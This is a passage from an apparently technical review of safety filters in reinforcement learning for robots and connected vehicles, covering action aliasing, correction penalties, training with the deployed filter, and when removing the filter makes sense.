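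The trials show that the behaviour carried over from simulation to a real machine. They are weaker evidence of its reliability, because there are no counts of attempts and failures. The stair reward also included a changed foot-clearance term and a penalty on foot force, so the barrier may not be the only cause of the behaviour. A barrier that is valid for a point with freely chosen velocity is not necessarily valid for a walking robot, which needs a step or more to stop.

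### Action aliasing

Action aliasing probably explains the 38.7% result. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses this term for a filter mapping many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. In the braking example, at 6 m and 4 m/s, the filter makes the car brake at 1.5 m/s² whether the policy proposed 0, 0.5 or 1 m/s². The next state and the reward are identical, so an accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value, and training does not steer the policy toward the least dangerous one.

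This can hurt performance even while the filter is on. Suppose the best action for the task is to brake at 1.8 m/s². If the policy proposes coasting, changing the proposal to braking at 1 m/s² makes no difference, so nothing moves the policy towards 1.8. In a quadrotor example from Markgraf and colleagues, the policy settled on an unsafe proposal after 50 updates with the filter on, and the corrected action was not the best safe one. Without the filter, 50 updates reached the optimum.

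Some designers treat the filter as part of the policy instead of part of the environment, and pass the training gradient through it. Emam and colleagues favour this because a filter hidden in the environment can change its output abruptly near unsafe states, which makes learning difficult. But aliasing then appears in the filter's own derivative. Differentiating the formula for a corrected action gives

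I − ccᵀ/‖c‖²,

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix removes the part of the gradient that lies along c. A robot pushing against an obstacle can still learn to slide sideways, but it cannot learn to stop pushing. For the car, which has only one action, the derivative is zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable value. For some algorithms with stochastic policies, the training updates are also identical. For deterministic policies the updates differ, and in experiments aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. One reason is that a critic learned from data is never exactly flat, and its errors can leave a nonzero gradient for updating the policy.

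The usual remedy is to subtract w‖â − a‖² from the reward, where â is the proposed action and a is the corrected one. With w = 1, the car loses 2.25 points for proposing to coast, 0.25 for proposing 1 m/s² and nothing for 1.5 m/s². This restores the slope, so the policy moves towards actions that need no correction. The penalty also changes the objective, since the policy may now avoid useful states where the filter would step in. When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty cannot restore the missing derivative, so designers add the penalty to the policy loss or train a separate critic for it. With such remedies, a filter inside the policy performed about as well as one outside it, and sometimes better.

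### Connected vehicles with and without filters

The study by Xu and colleagues tests policies and filters separately. Of the thirty driving policies that ran without a filter, those trained with the braking-based reward were the safest, but they still collided on both maps. On the training map, their vehicles reached their exits almost as often as those trained with the time-to-collision reward (1.05 against 1.08 per second). During training, they drove at about 39% of the speed limit, compared with 47% to 51% for the others, so lower speed may explain part of the improvement in safety.

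Even training with the best reward therefore left some collisions for a filter to prevent. To make the test hard, Xu and colleagues used ten policies from early in training, which drove fast and collided often. They tuned each filter's settings, then ran the policies with each filter on both maps, for a total of 60 simulated minutes per filter. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
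|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step condition, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup over a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Replace unsafe actions with full braking | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Braking-based barrier | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

A run lost the guarantee if it reached a step where full braking by every vehicle could no longer keep the required clearances. Only the backup-based filters, which check that a fallback manoeuvre is still available, avoided all collisions. Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step where no available action met the filter's condition, and these filters had to relax it with slack in 18% to 59% of steps. More accurate vehicle shapes did not help much. There were still collisions with the one-step filter that used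 exact shapes, but none with a backup-based filter that used simplified ones.

The braking-based filter can always find an action, because full braking is allowed as long as the margin B defined here starts at zero or above. Let B be the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle braked to a standstill from now on, keeping to its route. The filter requires B at the next step to be at least ρB, with ρ between 0 and 1. If every vehicle does brake, the manoeuvre predicted at the next step is the rest of the one predicted now, so its smallest margin cannot be lower. Full braking therefore meets the conditions for all vehicles and lane edges at the same time.

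If the calculation is split between two vehicles and each only keeps clear of the other's predicted braking path, both can depart from their own predicted paths and come too close. A version of the filter with this flaw lost the guarantee in 4 of 60 runs, though no vehicles collided. In the final version, both vehicles measure their departures along the same agreed direction, and the filter divides the available gap between them.

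Sixty runs without a collision would alone bound the collision rate at only about 5% per run. The proof supports a stronger claim, but it assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and exchange positions and routes without delay. It covers only the sampling instants, which are 0.1 seconds apart. The simulator used the same equations as the filter, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model is wrong.

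Xu and colleagues also continued training the unsafe policies with the braking-based filter in place and a penalty for each correction. No collisions happened during this training. Afterwards, in eight-minute tests with the filter off, the collision rate had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, which is still one collision every 25 km. With the filter on, the share of actions it changed fell from 13.7% to 6.1%.

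In a final test, filtered policies replaced the human drivers of all 1,264 vehicles in recorded roundabout traffic. No vehicles collided, and the median trip took 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 for the human drivers. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so vehicles often entered the ring in front of others and made them brake. Typical jerk was also about four times as high as with human drivers. The recordings contained only cars and vans, so the test did not include pedestrians, who would not broadcast their routes.

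### Training with the filter that will be deployed

Adding the filter only after training the policy usually gives safe but clumsy behaviour, because the filter's corrections take the machine to states that were rare in training. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) call this problem policy–filter mismatch in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*.

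*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tests a run-time safety filter on a simulated quadrotor whose task is to fly a vertical loop that peaks half a metre above the permitted ceiling. The filter allows an action only if a learned recovery policy could still bring the quadrotor back to a small region where a simple controller is proven safe. The recovery policy does not have to be proven safe, because the filter simulates its path at every step. The guarantee assumes a known model without random disturbances and a starting state from which recovery works.

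The policy trained and flown with this filter was safe in all test flights. Adding the filter only after training also gave 100% safety, but the tracking error was 41% to 45% higher. Removing the filter after training with it reduced safety to 0%, as expected, because the reward encouraged the quadrotor to follow the loop through the ceiling and only the filter prevented this.

In the same experiment, policies trained with a heavy penalty and flown without a filter stayed below the ceiling in 99.9% of flights, and the worst violation was 4 mm. But their position error was 1.14 m, compared with 0.59 m for the policy trained with the filter. A policy without a filter may have to stay farther from the limit to allow for its own mistakes, so a good filter can improve performance as well as safety.

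The quality of the filter affects performance. When Yun and colleagues replaced the learned recovery policy with a simpler, hand-designed one, the filter allowed fewer manoeuvres and the position error rose from 0.59 m to 1.34 m. In principle, a perfect filter does not lower the best performance a safe policy can achieve, because it changes only actions from which safety would no longer be assured, and the best safe policy never proposes one. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a recent proof of this for a single robot and extend the idea to two competing robots that both commit to safe play.

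Wu and colleagues ran experiments on a game in which each of two four-legged robots tries to cross the other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The policy trained with a filter won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding the same filter to an already trained PPO-Lagrangian policy raised its share of safe games from 69.1% to 91.5%, but the policy still won only 44.6%. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter to one set of policies cut their wins from 68.1% to 46.0% without making them safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without a filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter constantly interrupts them. Their filter was learned and had no proof of safety, which is why even the best policies broke a rule in about one game in ten.

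### When removing the filter makes sense

The case for removing the filter is strongest when the filter would work badly on the real machine. Yang, Werner and colleagues point to noisy state estimates and a humanoid's limited computing power. A filter that relies on a wrong position estimate can make a needless or even harmful correction, whereas a policy trained on noisy observations can learn to allow for the noise. But training cannot supply information that the sensors never capture, and without the filter, the evidence for safety is a measured failure rate rather than a proof.

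Penalising the filter's corrections in training is still worthwhile if the filter can run after deployment. The system can then fall back on what the policy has learned if a sensor or solver fails, and frequent corrections in use are an early sign that conditions have changed. The designer should test the policy with and without the filter, because a policy can have a high success rate with the filter on and still perform poorly without it, like the one whose success rate alone was only 38.7%.

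Sometimes a run-time filter is not possible. The humanoid's stair barrier used the position of the next riser, which was available in the simulator. The real robot could not see the stairs and estimated them from its joint movements, so a run-time filter could not have calculated h. For a robot like that, evidence of safety has to come from counting falls over many staircases.
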